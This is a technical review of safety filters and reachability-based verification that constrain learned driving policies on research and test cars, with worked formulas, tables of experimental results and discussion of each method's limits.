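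The other driver was a neural network with three hidden layers of 64 neurons, which received the car's state and the curvature of the next 1.5 m of track. It learned to imitate an MPC controller built for fast laps. In each round of training, the network drove the real car, the MPC controller computed what it would have done in each state the network had reached, and the network trained on these corrections. This method normally exposes the car to the network's early mistakes, but here the filter intervened several times in the first round, when the network tried to cut corners. By the fifth round, it made almost no major interventions. Tearle and colleagues show the size of the interventions as colours along the path but give no count, so the intervention rate is unknown.

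### Limiting the distance from a robust controller

Lelkó and Németh (2024), in *Optimal Motion Design for Autonomous Vehicles With Learning Aided Robust Control*, start from a robust controller that follows the centre of the track and computes a command $u_R$. A network trained by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and error in simulation, proposes its own command $u_L$. The car executes

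$$u=u_R+\Delta,\qquad |\Delta|\le\bar\Delta,$$

and the supervisor chooses the $\Delta$ that brings $u$ closest to $u_L$. If the robust controller steers by 0.05 rad, the network proposes 0.30 rad and the limit $\bar\Delta$ is 0.164 rad, the car steers by 0.214 rad.

Because of this limit, the designer can treat the network as a disturbance. Take again the car whose controller halves its distance from the lane centre at each step while the wind pushes it by at most 0.1 m. If a learned driver may push it by up to $\bar\Delta$ metres as well, the error follows

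$$e_{k+1}=0.5\,e_k+w_k+\Delta_k,$$

and a car that starts in the centre never strays further than $(0.1+\bar\Delta)/0.5$. For $\bar\Delta=0.1$ m this is 0.4 m, twice the distance without the learned driver. The bound holds for every possible network, including an untrained one, so the proof survives retraining or replacement of the network.

On the real vehicle model, Lelkó and Németh design the steering controller with the H-infinity method and include $\Delta$ among the disturbances. They scale the signals so that a norm below 1 means that the controller meets its requirements. A larger $\bar\Delta$ gives the network more freedom but also raises the norm. They increased $\bar\Delta$ until the norm reached 0.99, at $\bar\Delta = 0.164$ rad, or about 9 degrees of steering. The largest sideways error they found for this controller was 0.92 m, which they used as a second limit in the supervisor.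 The supervisor predicts the car's path and rejects any $\Delta$ that would push the sideways error past this limit. If no permitted $\Delta$ satisfies the limit, the supervisor sets $\Delta$ to zero and brakes as hard as possible.

The norm limits energy rather than peak error, so the 0.92 m figure does not follow from the norm alone. The design also relies on a linear tyre model.

The network's behaviour depends on its reward. At each step it receives

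$$R=-A\,e^2-B\,\delta^2+\Delta p,$$

where $e$ is the distance from the centre line, $\delta$ the steering angle and $\Delta p$ the progress along the track. Lelkó and Németh trained networks with different weights and let them drive in simulation without the supervisor:

| Weight $A$ on error | Weight $B$ on steering | Largest error | Lap time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.75 m | 12.5 s |
| 10 | 0 | 0.54 m | 12.85 s |
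| 30 | 0 | 0.26 m | 13.55 s |
| 25 | 0 | 0.29 m | 13.55 s |
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.66 m | 13.4 s |
| 25 | 0.8 | 0.21 m | 14.6 s |

With a small $A$ the network cuts corners, and with a large one it follows the centre line but steers in rapid oscillations. A penalty on steering removes most of the oscillation but reduces speed somewhat. If both weights are too large, standing still gives the highest reward, because the reward is then zero instead of negative. Adjusting the weights shifts the balance between speed and accuracy but does not guarantee an error limit on a new track.

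Lelkó and Németh then tested a network with weights of 0.1 and 0.5 on a 1:10 scale car, using a track marked with cones in a 10 by 12 m area. Without the supervisor, the car completed the first lap in 11.05 s and left the track on the second. It had taken a turn too fast and leaned so far that its laser scanner gave inaccurate measurements. The position estimate became unreliable, the steering began to oscillate, and the car missed the next bend. With the supervisor, the car completed both laps, taking 14.24 s for the first, 29% longer than without it.

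The supervisor accepted most of the network's steering commands but often overrode its speed commands. The safe speed came from the formula $v\le\sqrt{a_{y,\max}/\kappa}$, which limits the lateral acceleration in a bend of curvature $\kappa$. Because the H-infinity design covers only the steering, a speed limit alone might have kept the car on the track, and the test does not show how much the robust steering controller contributed.

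The Zurich filter can accept a command very different from the centre-line controller's if a safe plan follows. The Budapest supervisor limits even harmless deviations, but its central guarantee does not depend on solving a nonlinear planning problem at every step. In a simulation on a model racetrack, the network and supervisor together took 4 to 26 ms per step, compared with 58 to 171 ms for an MPC racing controller.

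### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function gives a filter that needs no plan at all. The designer chooses a function $h$ of the state that is positive or zero in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. Dallas, Lew and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle*, state the standard condition, which in short form is

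$$\dot h(x,u)\ge-\gamma\,h(x).$$

The safety margin $h$ may shrink, but more slowly the smaller it gets. At $h=0$ it may not shrink at all, so a system that starts in the safe set stays there. If the state changes as $\dot x=f(x)+g(x)u$, the condition is linear in the command $u$, and the filter solves a small quadratic program:

$$\min_u\|u-u_d\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\nabla h\cdot\bigl(f(x)+g(x)u\bigr)\ge-\gamma\,h(x).$$

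It is the same search for the nearest safe command as in Zurich, reduced to a single step.

Consider again the car that approaches a stationary queue. Let $s$ be the gap, $v$ the speed, $u$ the acceleration, and $b=4$ m/s² the braking that the wet road allows. A natural choice for $h$ is the gap left over after full braking,

$$h=s-\frac{v^2}{2b}.$$

Since $\dot s=-v$ and $\dot v=u$, the margin changes at the rate $\dot h=-v-vu/b$, and the condition becomes

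$$u\le b\left(\frac{\gamma h}{v}-1\right).$$

At 20 m/s the braking distance is 50 m. With a gap of 70 m, $h$ is 20 m, and $\gamma=0.5$ per second gives $u\le-2$ m/s². If the learned driver commands zero acceleration, the filter brakes at 2 m/s². If the driver already brakes at 3 m/s², the filter changes nothing. At a gap of 50 m, the filter requires the full 4 m/s² of braking.

If the designer had used the gap $s$ as $h$, its rate of change would have been $-v$, which does not contain the acceleration, so the filter would have had nothing to adjust. Position limits cause this difficulty in most mechanical systems, and high-order barrier functions deal with it by differentiating once more.

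Disturbances require an extra term. If the state changes as $\dot x=f+gu+d$ with an unknown $d$ of size at most $D$, the worst disturbance reduces $h$ as fast as it can, and the condition becomes

$$\nabla h\cdot(f+gu)-\|\nabla h\|\,D\ge-\gamma\,h.$$

Suppose that a slope or a weak brake can change the acceleration by 0.5 m/s² in either direction. The filter must then ask for 0.5 m/s² more braking at every moment. At the boundary that would be 4.5 m/s², which the wet road does not allow. The designer therefore has to compute $h$ with only 3.5 m/s² and keep the rest in reserve, just as the tube reserved some steering for the feedback. The safe gap at 20 m/s grows from 50 to 57 m. The table gives the largest acceleration that each filter allows at this speed, in m/s²:

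| Gap | $\gamma=0.5$ | $\gamma=1$ | $\gamma=0.5$, with disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 m | 0 | 4 | −1.1 |
| 70 m | −2 | 0 | −2.9 |
| 60 m | −3 | −2 | −3.8 |
| 50 m | −4 | −4 | no guarantee |

A smaller $\gamma$ makes the filter brake earlier and more gently. A predictive filter without such a parameter could let the driver hold 20 m/s until the gap has shrunk to almost 50 m, and then the filter would brake fully.

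*Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles* (2022) applies this kind of robust design to a real automated truck and models the difference between commanded and actual acceleration as the disturbance. A fixed bound often makes such filters too cautious. *Safe Controller Synthesis with Tunable Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2021) adds a tunable function that makes them less cautious while keeping the safety guarantee for bounded disturbances.

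*Neural Barriers* (Pan, Catellani and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates the disturbance during operation. A small network learns the difference between the model and the real motion, and conformal prediction, which derives an error bound from recent errors, supplies the remaining $D$. The paper demonstrates the method on a 38 g quadrotor in a 7.6 m/s wind. However, the guarantee is only as strong as the chosen coverage, which was 60% in the simulations.

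### Learning the barrier function

The braking car has a simple $h$ because braking distance has a formula. There is no such formula for a car sliding through a bend, and finding a valid $h$ for it often takes an expert. Dallas and colleagues also criticise standard barrier filters because they use only the current state and may intervene late and abruptly.

Dallas and colleagues address this by including the prediction in $h$. For each state, $h$ estimates how much distance from the track edge the best possible driving could maintain over a given horizon. An exact calculation becomes impractical as the number of state variables grows, and their car model has eight, so they train a neural network to approximate it. Random training states are mostly far from danger and provide little information about the boundary of the safe set. They therefore add states from trajectories that just touch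 the track edge without crossing it, which they compute backwards in time. The filter takes about 3 ms per step. They tested it on a real car with a human driver, on an oval with turns of 12 m radius.

The invariance proof holds only if $h$ is correct, and a learned $h$ may be wrong, particularly in states unlike its training data. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) corrects a filter with a learned $h$ while it runs. Its network predicts how safe a proposed action is. One step later, a new observation gives an updated value, and the filter records how much the prediction overestimated safety. It uses a quantile $q$ of these errors as an extra margin and switches to a learned fallback whenever the predicted safety is too low to cover that margin.

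The filter adjusts the quantile with the rule

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\lambda(\alpha-\text{err}_t),$$

where $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the margin was too small and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ is a small step size. A lower $\alpha_t$ means a higher quantile and more caution. As in Wischnewski's quantile estimator, the increases and decreases balance at the chosen error rate, so with $\alpha=0.2$ the margin fails in about one step in five in the long run.

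In a simulated task, a car had to reach goals between obstacles using only camera images. The table gives averages over runs of 1,000 steps:

| Driver | Unsafe steps | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 287 | 5.9 |
| Filter with fixed threshold | 140 | 1.2 |
| Calibrated filter, $\alpha=0.2$ | 36 | 1.2 |
| Calibrated filter, $\alpha=0.1$ | 20 | 0.8 |

Calibration clearly improves on the fixed threshold. However, a step counts as unsafe here if the learned function classifies it as unsafe, and the table does not include collisions. Huriot and colleagues call their guarantee soft. It limits the long-run share of errors but allows several in a row, and it does not certify that the fallback is safe.

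### Missing obstacles and lost time

Calibration helps with errors that appear in the filter's own predictions. If the perception software misses a cyclist, every prediction may look accurate until the collision. The predictive filter will find a plan through the cyclist's position, and the barrier function's margin will be large. False detections also cause trouble. The Munich car spun after detecting an obstacle that wasn't there. The Zurich experiment avoided these problems by using a known track and motion capture. In Budapest, the supervisor kept the car slow enough for its laser scanner to work, which prevented one perception error but would not have corrected it if it had occurred.

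Borquez and Fisac (2026), in *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies*, accept that a filter is only as good as its assumptions. They propose to widen the margin when the learned driver is in unfamiliar conditions. An autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and reconstructs it, receives the same laser scans as the driver. If it reconstructs a scan badly, the scan probably differs from the training data, and the confidence falls. The filter uses the barrier condition in steps,

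$$h_{k+1}-h_k\ge-\gamma\,h_k,$$

and the confidence sets $\gamma$ between 0.08 and 0.55. At low confidence the car may therefore give up at most 8% of its margin per step, and at high confidence 55%. Every setting is safe as long as the filter's assumptions hold, so a wrong confidence value cannot break the guarantee under those conditions.

They tested this in simulation with a driver trained on gentle left-hand corners and then sent onto tracks with sharp corners in both directions. At the friction coefficient the filter assumed, 1.05, the unfiltered driver crashed in 45 of 60 laps, and no filtered driver crashed. The average lap took 31.4 s with $\gamma$ fixed at 0.08, 30.4 s with $\gamma$ fixed at 0.55 and 30.2 s with the adaptive setting. Borquez and Fisac then reduced the friction coefficient to 0.6 without changing the filter. The unfiltered driver crashed in every lap, and the driver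 with $\gamma$ fixed at 0.55 crashed in 10. The drivers with $\gamma$ fixed at 0.08 and with the adaptive setting completed all 60 laps, and the adaptive setting was half a second faster per lap than 0.08.

The autoencoder cannot detect a slippery road, though. Its confidence fell at the sharp corners because their shape was unfamiliar, and low grip happened to matter most at those corners. The filter would have stayed permissive on a slippery corner with a familiar shape, and it would do the same if the car failed to detect a cyclist on an otherwise ordinary street. The cautious filter also had no crashes and added only about 4% to lap time on normal grip, so a designer could reasonably have chosen it for these tracks and left out the confidence estimate.

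Frequent intervention can reduce performance much more than that. The Budapest car took 29% longer for its first lap with the supervisor, and in the camera task the filters took control in more than 40% of the steps and prevented most of the goals. Training can reduce the conflict, as in Zurich, where the network learned to drive in a way that seldom triggered the filter. Performance is also lost needlessly because most filters receive only one proposed command. Suppose a learned driver assigns some probability to passing an obstacle on the right and more to passing on the left, but the left is unsafe. The safe command nearest to the proposal may be to brake behind the obstacle, even though the right side is free. *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies* (2026) gives the filter the driver's whole probability distribution over trajectories. The filter then looks for a safe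 trajectory with the smallest divergence from that distribution, using the Kullback–Leibler measure of how much two distributions differ.

A low intervention rate is weak evidence that a filter works. In *Energy-Aware Path Following* (2026), a simple filter tests several steering rates on a vehicle model and applies the admissible one closest to the learned driver's. Over 30 ordinary runs, it barely changed the average tracking error, from 0.387 to 0.386 m. When the car started up to 4.2 m off its path, the filter intervened often but did not prevent every departure from the corridor.

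## A full-size car that treats the other driver as an opponent

The supervised cars in Zurich and Budapest drove alone. At Stanford University, Leung, Schmerling and colleagues (2019) added a second driver in *On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Planning Frameworks for Human-Robot Vehicle Interactions*. Two cars started side by side and had to swap lanes within a limited time and distance, as when one car joins a motorway and the other leaves it. The autonomous car was X1, a 1,964 kg research vehicle with electronically controlled steering, throttle and brakes. A person controlled the other car.

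### What a prediction of the human leaves open

About three times a second, X1's planner uses a probabilistic model of human driving to predict what the other driver may do, then picks a trajectory that balances safety against other goals. This lets the car move slightly towards the other lane to signal its intention, which a very cautious planner could not do.

However, like DrivoR's scorer, the planner only weighs a collision against its other goals, so to save time it may accept a small risk that the other driver swerves into X1. That choice may be sensible on average, but it doesn't protect X1 when the driver does swerve. The planner's estimate of the risk may also be wrong, because a model of human behaviour may not capture rare dangerous actions. And if the driver swerves just after an update, X1 travels 2.7 m at 8 m/s before the next plan arrives.

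### Everywhere the other car could go

A planner can avoid using probabilities by computing the other car's forward reachable set, which contains every state the car could reach within a given time, and staying out of it. The problem, as with the pedestrian who might run into the road, is that this set keeps growing as the planner looks further ahead.

If a human driving beside X1 can start drifting towards it at 1 m/s at any moment, a planner that avoids every position the human could reach in the next five seconds needs a gap of 5 m, which is wider than a normal lane. Planners that use forward sets therefore keep the horizon short and recompute the sets often.

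But X1 can react. Suppose it accelerates sideways at 2 m/s² until it matches the human's drift of 1 m/s, which takes half a second. In that time the human moves 0.5 m and X1 moves 0.25 m, so the gap shrinks by 0.25 m and then stays constant. An initial gap of just over 0.25 m is therefore enough however long the human keeps drifting, provided X1 has room to move aside.

The backward reachable set accounts for this reaction by including only the states from which the other driver can force a collision whatever X1 does. In the example, if X1 is not yet moving sideways, these are the states with a gap of 0.25 m or less. Leung and colleagues chose the backward set because it lets X1 drive much closer to the other car while keeping the worst-case guarantee.

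### Solving the game backwards

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes the backward set by solving a game, starting from a relative state. Leung and colleagues describe X1 with six numbers (two for position and one each for heading, forward speed, sideways speed and yaw rate) and the other car with four (two for position and one each for heading and speed). Only the relative position and heading matter for a collision, so three numbers replace the six that describe the two cars' separate positions and headings. This reduces the joint state from ten numbers to seven.

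X1 chooses a steering angle and a driving or braking force, together written $u$. The other driver chooses a yaw rate and an acceleration, together written $d$. The calculation treats the other driver as an opponent who always picks the most dangerous $d$, however unlikely.

Let $\ell(x)$ be the distance between the outlines of the two cars in state $x$, negative if they overlap. The value function $V(x)$ is the smallest distance that will ever occur if X1 plays its best moves and the opponent plays the most dangerous ones. In short time steps, the calculation reads

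$$V_0(x)=\ell(x),\qquad V_{k+1}(x)=\min\Bigl\{\ell(x),\ \max_u\min_d V_k(x')\Bigr\},$$

where $x'$ is the state one step after $x$ under the moves $u$ and $d$. With no time left, the value is simply the current distance. With one step left, it is either the current distance or the distance X1 can secure against the opponent's worst reply, whichever is smaller. Repeating this extends the game further into the future. Leung and colleagues solve the continuous-time version, a partial differential equation named after Hamilton, Jacobi and Isaacs.

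The example above has a short formula for $V$. If $g$ is the gap and $w\le 1$ is the speed in m/s at which X1 already moves away from the human, then

$$V=g-\frac{(1-w)^2}{4}.$$

With a gap of 0.6 m and no sideways motion, $V$ is 0.35 m. At the same gap, if X1 is drifting towards the other car at 1 m/s, $V$ is −0.4 m and the opponent can force a collision.

The backward reachable set consists of all states with $V\le 0$. When X1 is faster than the other car, the set extends behind that car, because its human driver might brake hard. When the other car is faster, the set extends in front of it.

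Leung and colleagues ran the calculation until the set appeared to stop growing, so that the result would hold for any length of time. They gave both cars the same power, steering and friction limits, because an opponent with more power or grip could catch X1 from almost anywhere, and the set might then grow without limit. Against a more capable car, the guarantee would hold only for a limited time.

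$V$ has no formula when there are seven state variables, so a computer calculates it on a grid before the drive and stores the values in a lookup table. During the drive, X1 interpolates $V$ and its gradient from this table, which takes almost no time.

### Safe controls as a constraint

X1's tracking controller is an MPC that runs 100 times a second and looks about two seconds ahead. It follows the planner's trajectory while keeping to limits on friction and stability. At every step it also looks up $V$. As long as $V$ is above 0.05 m, the tracking problem stays unchanged. Once $V$ falls to that buffer, the controller adds the constraint

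$$\min_d\ \nabla V(x)\cdot f(x,u,d)\ \ge 0,$$

where $f$ gives the rate of change of the relative state. X1 may then use only controls that keep $V$ from falling, even against the opponent's worst move. This is the condition of a control barrier function with $\gamma=0$ and the other driver as the disturbance.

The controller has to solve its optimisation within 10 ms, so it replaces this condition with a linear one in the steering angle $\delta$ and the force $F$:

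$$m_1\delta+m_2F+b\ge 0.$$

Suppose each degree of steering away from the human raises $V$ by 0.1 m per second, each kilonewton of braking raises it by 0.05 m per second, and the opponent's worst move lowers it by 0.5 m per second. X1 can offset this drop by steering 5 degrees, braking with 10 kN, or steering 3 degrees and braking with 4 kN. The optimiser picks the combination that changes the planned trajectory least. Earlier reachability controllers switched to the single best evasive action near the boundary and ignored the plan until the danger had passed.

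In theory, the constraint only needs to apply to the next command. Leung and colleagues apply it to the next three because its linear version is only approximate. As in the Munich and Zurich work, the constraint is soft, so the real controller lacks the theory's strict guarantee.

### Careless and hostile drivers

In most trials the second car existed only in software, where a person drove it with a joystick and X1 received its exact position. It was never a full-size vehicle. Leung and colleagues scaled the motorway scenario down from an average of 28 m/s to about 8 m/s. They report that X1 avoided a collision even when the human driver swerved carelessly into its path or tried to hit it. However, someone with a joystick is unlikely to find the opponent's best move, so these trials were easier than the game in the calculation.

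Leung and colleagues compared three controllers: tracking alone, tracking with the reachability constraint, and one that switched to the best evasive action. When the human driver cut in, tracking alone did not react. The switching controller braked and swerved hard, leaving its lane by a wide margin. The constrained controller braked and swerved less than the switching one.

To compare the controllers over several drives, they measured how far $V$ fell below zero and for how long, and how strongly the car accelerated, braked and cornered. The constrained controller was almost as safe as the switching one and almost as smooth as tracking alone. To compare paths directly, they simulated all three controllers with a fixed planned trajectory. In reality the planner would have issued a new trajectory after a third of a second, so this comparison probably makes tracking alone look somewhat worse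 than it is.

They also simulated a simpler controller without a game. At every step, it predicted that the other car would keep its current speed and heading, and it kept X1 clear of that path. When the human driver curved into X1's lane, the controller kept correcting its prediction, but by the time the prediction showed the danger, X1 could no longer avoid the collision.

In some of the faster trials, the constrained controller made X1 swerve smoothly but completely out of its lane. Because a real road might have a wall there, Leung and colleagues simulated one and tried two ways of avoiding it. With a second reachability table for the wall, X1 reacted only at the last moment, braked almost to a standstill and then steered as far as it could. With ordinary limits on its sideways position over the whole two-second plan, it steered back smoothly. They recommend ordinary limits for static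 obstacles, because X1 does not need to anticipate how a wall will move.

In the last set of trials, the other car was a one-tenth-scale remote-controlled model with a mast that X1's laser scanners could detect. At an average of 4 m/s, X1 had to estimate the model's position and speed from noisy measurements. It again avoided the other car in the example that Leung and colleagues show, but they call these results preliminary.

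### Where the table and the car disagree

In all cases, on the road and in simulation, $V$ fell below zero for a time, when, according to the table, a perfect opponent could have forced a collision. X1 avoided one because the human was not a perfect opponent, so the trials do not confirm the guarantee in its strict sense.

Leung and colleagues trace the failure mainly to the steering. In the table, X1 can set any steering angle at once, but the real car needs about two seconds to steer from 18 degrees on one side to 18 degrees on the other. Its wheels can turn by only 6 degrees in 0.3 s, while in one trial $V$ fell from about 0.5 m to −0.3 m within a few tenths of a second.

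A larger buffer does not solve this. When the cars drive side by side at 8 m/s, $V$ is about 0.5 m. A buffer larger than that might give the steering enough time, but it would also push X1 out of its lane at the start of every lane swap, even beside a careful driver.

The model is too pessimistic about the other car because it allows the human driver to change the curvature of the path instantly, which no real car can do. As a result, X1 sometimes swerved when the human was staying in lane, slightly off centre. A more accurate model would reduce needless swerves as well as dangerous ones, but it would need X1's steering angle and the human's yaw rate as additional states, for a total of nine states.

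Separate tables for the human and the wall can also overstate X1's safety. X1 may be able to avoid the human by swerving right and the wall by staying left, yet have no way to avoid both. *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* (Jang and Xiao, 2026) proves that the smallest of several separate values can overestimate safety in this way but never underestimate it. A single table for the whole scene would avoid this error, but it would need even more states.

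With several cars and a concrete barrier, there may be no guaranteed escape. Leung and colleagues suggest that $V$ should then measure how severe a collision would be, for example by its kinetic energy, so that the car chooses a slow or glancing impact over a fast one.

### How the grid grows

Each additional state multiplies the size of the table. With 50 grid points per state, $n$ states need $50^n$ cells:

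| States | Cells | Memory at 4 bytes per cell |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.25 million | 25 MB |
| 5 | 313 million | 1.3 GB |
| 6 | 15.6 billion | 63 GB |
| 7 | 781 billion | 3.1 TB |
| 8 | 39 trillion | 156 TB |
| 9 | 2 quadrillion | 7.8 PB |

Leung and colleagues used a very coarse grid to make the seven-state calculation manageable, with 13 points for each of the two position coordinates and 9 for each of the other five states, or about 10 million cells. The calculation took about 70 hours on an eight-core processor. *On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Probabilistic Planning Frameworks* (Leung, Schmerling and colleagues, 2018), an earlier account, reports 16 hours for the same grid on a slightly faster processor. At 70 hours per 10 million cells, a grid with 50 points per state would take more than 600 years. Adding two more states at 9 points each to the original grid would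 multiply the 70 hours by 81, to about 236 days.

The coarse grid reduces accuracy. Neighbouring points are 2.5 m apart lengthwise, 0.83 m apart sideways and 22.5 degrees apart in heading. The controller interpolates between them, so the values it uses may be wrong by more than the 0.05 m buffer that activates the constraint. Leung and colleagues give the grid as another possible reason why $V$ fell below zero.

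Grid methods have since moved little beyond this limit. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) puts the limit at six continuous state variables, and Jang and Xiao give the same number a year later.

### Learned value functions

A neural network can replace the table, because its size need not grow exponentially with the number of state variables. DeepReach, the best-known method, trains a network until its output approximately satisfies the Hamilton-Jacobi equation at many sampled states, so it can train without known correct values. However, it needs accurate gradients of $V$, which are hard to learn where $V$ has kinks. Reinforcement learning avoids these gradients, but it trains the value, the driver and the opponent at the same time, so each learns from targets that keep changing.

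Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026) combine the two approaches in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*. They train their network on the last stretch of the game first, then freeze that part before moving to the preceding stretch. They find the best moves by comparing the extremes of the allowed range, where the best move in such games usually lies. They tested the method on problems with up to 80 states and on a small remote-controlled car. A grid with 50 points per state would need about $10^{136}$ cells for 80 states.

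The network's outputs are approximate, and errors matter most at the boundary of the safe set, where they can change whether the controller intervenes. Sampling methods have a similar weakness. *HJ-Gauss* (2026) estimates the value by random sampling and reports its largest errors near the boundary.

The errors are also difficult to measure. Dallas and colleagues could not compute the exact safe set for the eight-state car model behind their learned safety filter, so they used a larger network, trained for longer, as the reference. Failure rates ranged from 0.66 for a small, briefly trained network to about 0.08 for the best ones. Agreement between two networks is weaker evidence than agreement with an exact solution, because both networks may make the same mistake.

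*Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering* (Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues, 2026) tests a learned value function on a full-size car at its handling limits. The eight-state model includes the steering angle and the drive force, so the network accounts for the steering delay that the Stanford table left out. The network also takes the track edges ahead and the assumed friction coefficient as inputs. A professional driver tried to leave a marked corridor at up to 20.8 m/s, and accelerations reached 0.99 g. The filter changed the driver's commands 84% of the time, and the car's centre of gravity stayed inside the corridor in every session.

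Sahin and colleagues call their result an "uncertified certificate". In their simulations, the filter's safety depended heavily on the friction coefficient it assumed. With a true coefficient of 0.92, an error of 0.10 caused no failures, but the car left the corridor in 40% of runs when the filter assumed a value 0.20 too low and in 43% when it assumed one 0.20 too high. Underestimating friction is also dangerous because the filter then gives commands that do not suit the car's real grip. On a slippery road with a true coefficient of 0.72, assuming 0.92 led to failures in 73% of runs. The tests on the real car covered only errors of up to 0.12. The opponent in this game is a bounded disturbance to the car's yaw and sideways motion, not another driver, so the result does not carry over to a lane swap.

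Jang and Xiao try to make the remaining errors harmless. Let $W(x,\tau)$ be the network's estimate of the value with $\tau$ seconds left. If it satisfies

$$W\le\ell(x)\quad\text{and}\quad\max_u\nabla W\cdot f(x,u)-\frac{\partial W}{\partial\tau}\ge 0\ \text{ wherever } W\ge 0,$$

then every state with $W\ge 0$ is truly safe, although the network may reject some safe states. DeepReach instead trains its network to satisfy an equation. Jang and Xiao prove that a function can satisfy this equation everywhere except at its kinks and still overestimate safety. They therefore penalise only violations of the inequality, and otherwise reward the network for declaring as many states safe as possible.

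The tests used a simulated quadrotor with ten state variables, which started from states that the network had classified as safe. Among dense obstacles it collided in 0.16% of runs, compared with 0.29% with a DeepReach network trained specially for each scene. In a larger room the figures were 0.025% and 13.2%. The network was more conservative than DeepReach, however. Among dense obstacles it classified only 79% of the reference safe states as safe, while DeepReach classified almost all of them correctly.

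These are observed rates for the tested scenes, and Jang and Xiao claim no formal guarantee. Training checks the inequality only at sampled states, so it could be violated between them. Their method also assumes that no disturbance acts on the vehicle, so it doesn't account for the opponent that Leung and colleagues wanted to protect X1 from. Statistical tests can put a probabilistic bound on a learned network's errors. But as Sahin and colleagues note, such bounds usually apply to a single fixed model and set of constraints, and extending them to changing roads and grip takes further work.

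## Checking every planned trajectory on a BMW test car

The Stanford table took 70 hours to compute and covers a single opponent. A city street has many road users and a layout that changes at every junction, so a check for city driving has to work with whatever the sensors and the map show at that moment. Pek and Althoff describe such a check in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*. It examines every trajectory before the car may drive it, and they tested it on a BMW 7 Series with a planner deliberately made to drive badly.

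The check is meant to ensure legal safety, meaning that the car causes no accident as long as all other road users obey the traffic rules. This is a weaker guarantee than the one at Stanford, which covered any move the other driver's car could physically make. A collision is still possible if someone breaks a rule, but Pek and Althoff argue that the calculation would then show that the other party was at fault.

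### What other road users may lawfully do

The check uses a set-based prediction, which contains every place that a road user could lawfully occupy at each future moment, whereas ordinary planners predict each road user's most likely movement. Pek and Althoff compute the set-based prediction with SPOT, a tool that combines physical limits with the lanes and rules on the map. In the BMW tests, the limits were 5 m/s² for other vehicles' acceleration and braking and 2 m/s for pedestrians' walking speed.

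If a car ahead is driving at 13.9 m/s (50 km/h) and is not allowed to go faster, it can cover at most 41.7 m in three seconds. If it brakes at 5 m/s², it stops after 19.3 m. Three seconds from now it could therefore be anywhere on a 22 m stretch of its lane, or on a similar stretch of the next lane if it is allowed to change lanes.

Like the forward reachable sets in the Stanford example, these regions soon grow too large to avoid altogether. The check therefore allows the intended trajectory to enter them, as long as the car can still escape before reaching them.

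### An escape route for every plan

The escape route has to end in what Pek and Althoff call an invariably safe set. This is an invariant set that changes over time, because it depends on where the others could be. It contains the states from which the car can avoid all lawful movements of others indefinitely, for instance by stopping in its lane or by following at a safe distance. If $x(t)$ is the state along the intended trajectory and $S(t)$ the invariably safe set, the last moment at which the car can still escape is

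$$t_{\text{react}}=\sup\{t: x(t)\in S(t)\}.$$

The check keeps the intended trajectory up to this time-to-react and appends a fail-safe trajectory, which avoids every predicted region and ends in the invariably safe set. The car may drive the combination only if the check has found both parts. While the car drives the first part, the planner proposes a new trajectory and the check starts again. If the new check succeeds, the new combination replaces the old one and the car never uses the old fail-safe trajectory. If it fails, the car stays on the old combination and follows it into the fail-safe part unless a later check succeeds in time.

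The safety proof applies recursive feasibility to these cycles. The car starts at a standstill, which is safe, and after that it can always keep its last verified combination. That combination stays valid because the earlier prediction already included everything other road users could lawfully do in the meantime, and new measurements can only rule out some of those possibilities.

As with the Budapest supervisor, the proof holds for any planner, learned or not. Pek and Althoff do not use learning for the fail-safe trajectory itself, because that part must meet strict time limits and auditors must be able to inspect it.

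### The safe following distance

For a car that follows another, the invariably safe set comes down to a minimum distance. The best-known formula for it belongs to Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules that the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed in 2017. Let $v_r$ be the speed of the rear car and $v_f$ that of the front car. The front car may brake at up to $B$. The rear car needs a response time $\rho$, during which it may still accelerate at up to $a$, and then brakes at $b$ or harder. The distance is

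$$d=\max\left(0,\ v_r\rho+\frac{a\rho^2}{2}+\frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2b}-\frac{v_f^2}{2B}\right).$$

Suppose that both cars drive at 30 m/s (108 km/h), with $\rho=0.5$ s, $a=2$ m/s², $b=4$ m/s² and $B=8$ m/s². During the response time, the rear car covers 15.25 m and speeds up to 31 m/s. It then needs another 120.1 m to stop, while the front car stops in 56.25 m. In total, the rear car travels about 79 m farther than the front car.

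This is the robust constraint from the car-and-queue example, with a second car added. The distance must be enough for every braking rate of the front car up to $B$ and every acceleration of the rear car up to $a$, and the worst case is when both are at their maximum. Comparing the two stopping points is enough when the front car brakes at least as hard as the rear car. If the rear car can brake harder, the two may touch while both are still moving, and Pek and Althoff give a second formula for that case.

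The assumptions matter more than the speed of the computer. The table changes one value at a time and leaves both cars at 30 m/s:

| Assumption changed | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| None | 79 m |
| No acceleration during the response | 71 m |
| Response time 1 s | 103 m |
| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² | 39 m |
| Rear car brakes at 8 m/s² | 19 m |

Most of the 79 m comes from assuming that the front car brakes twice as hard as the rear car. Assuming 8 m/s² for both shortens the distance by 60 m, but the guarantee then fails on a wet road where the rear car reaches only 4 m/s².

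Pek and Althoff leave out the acceleration during the response, so their formula corresponds to the second row. In the BMW tests, they limited the car's own braking to 4 m/s² and set its reaction time to 0.3 s. If the front car brakes at 5 m/s², the formula gives a following distance of only 9 m at 13.9 m/s.

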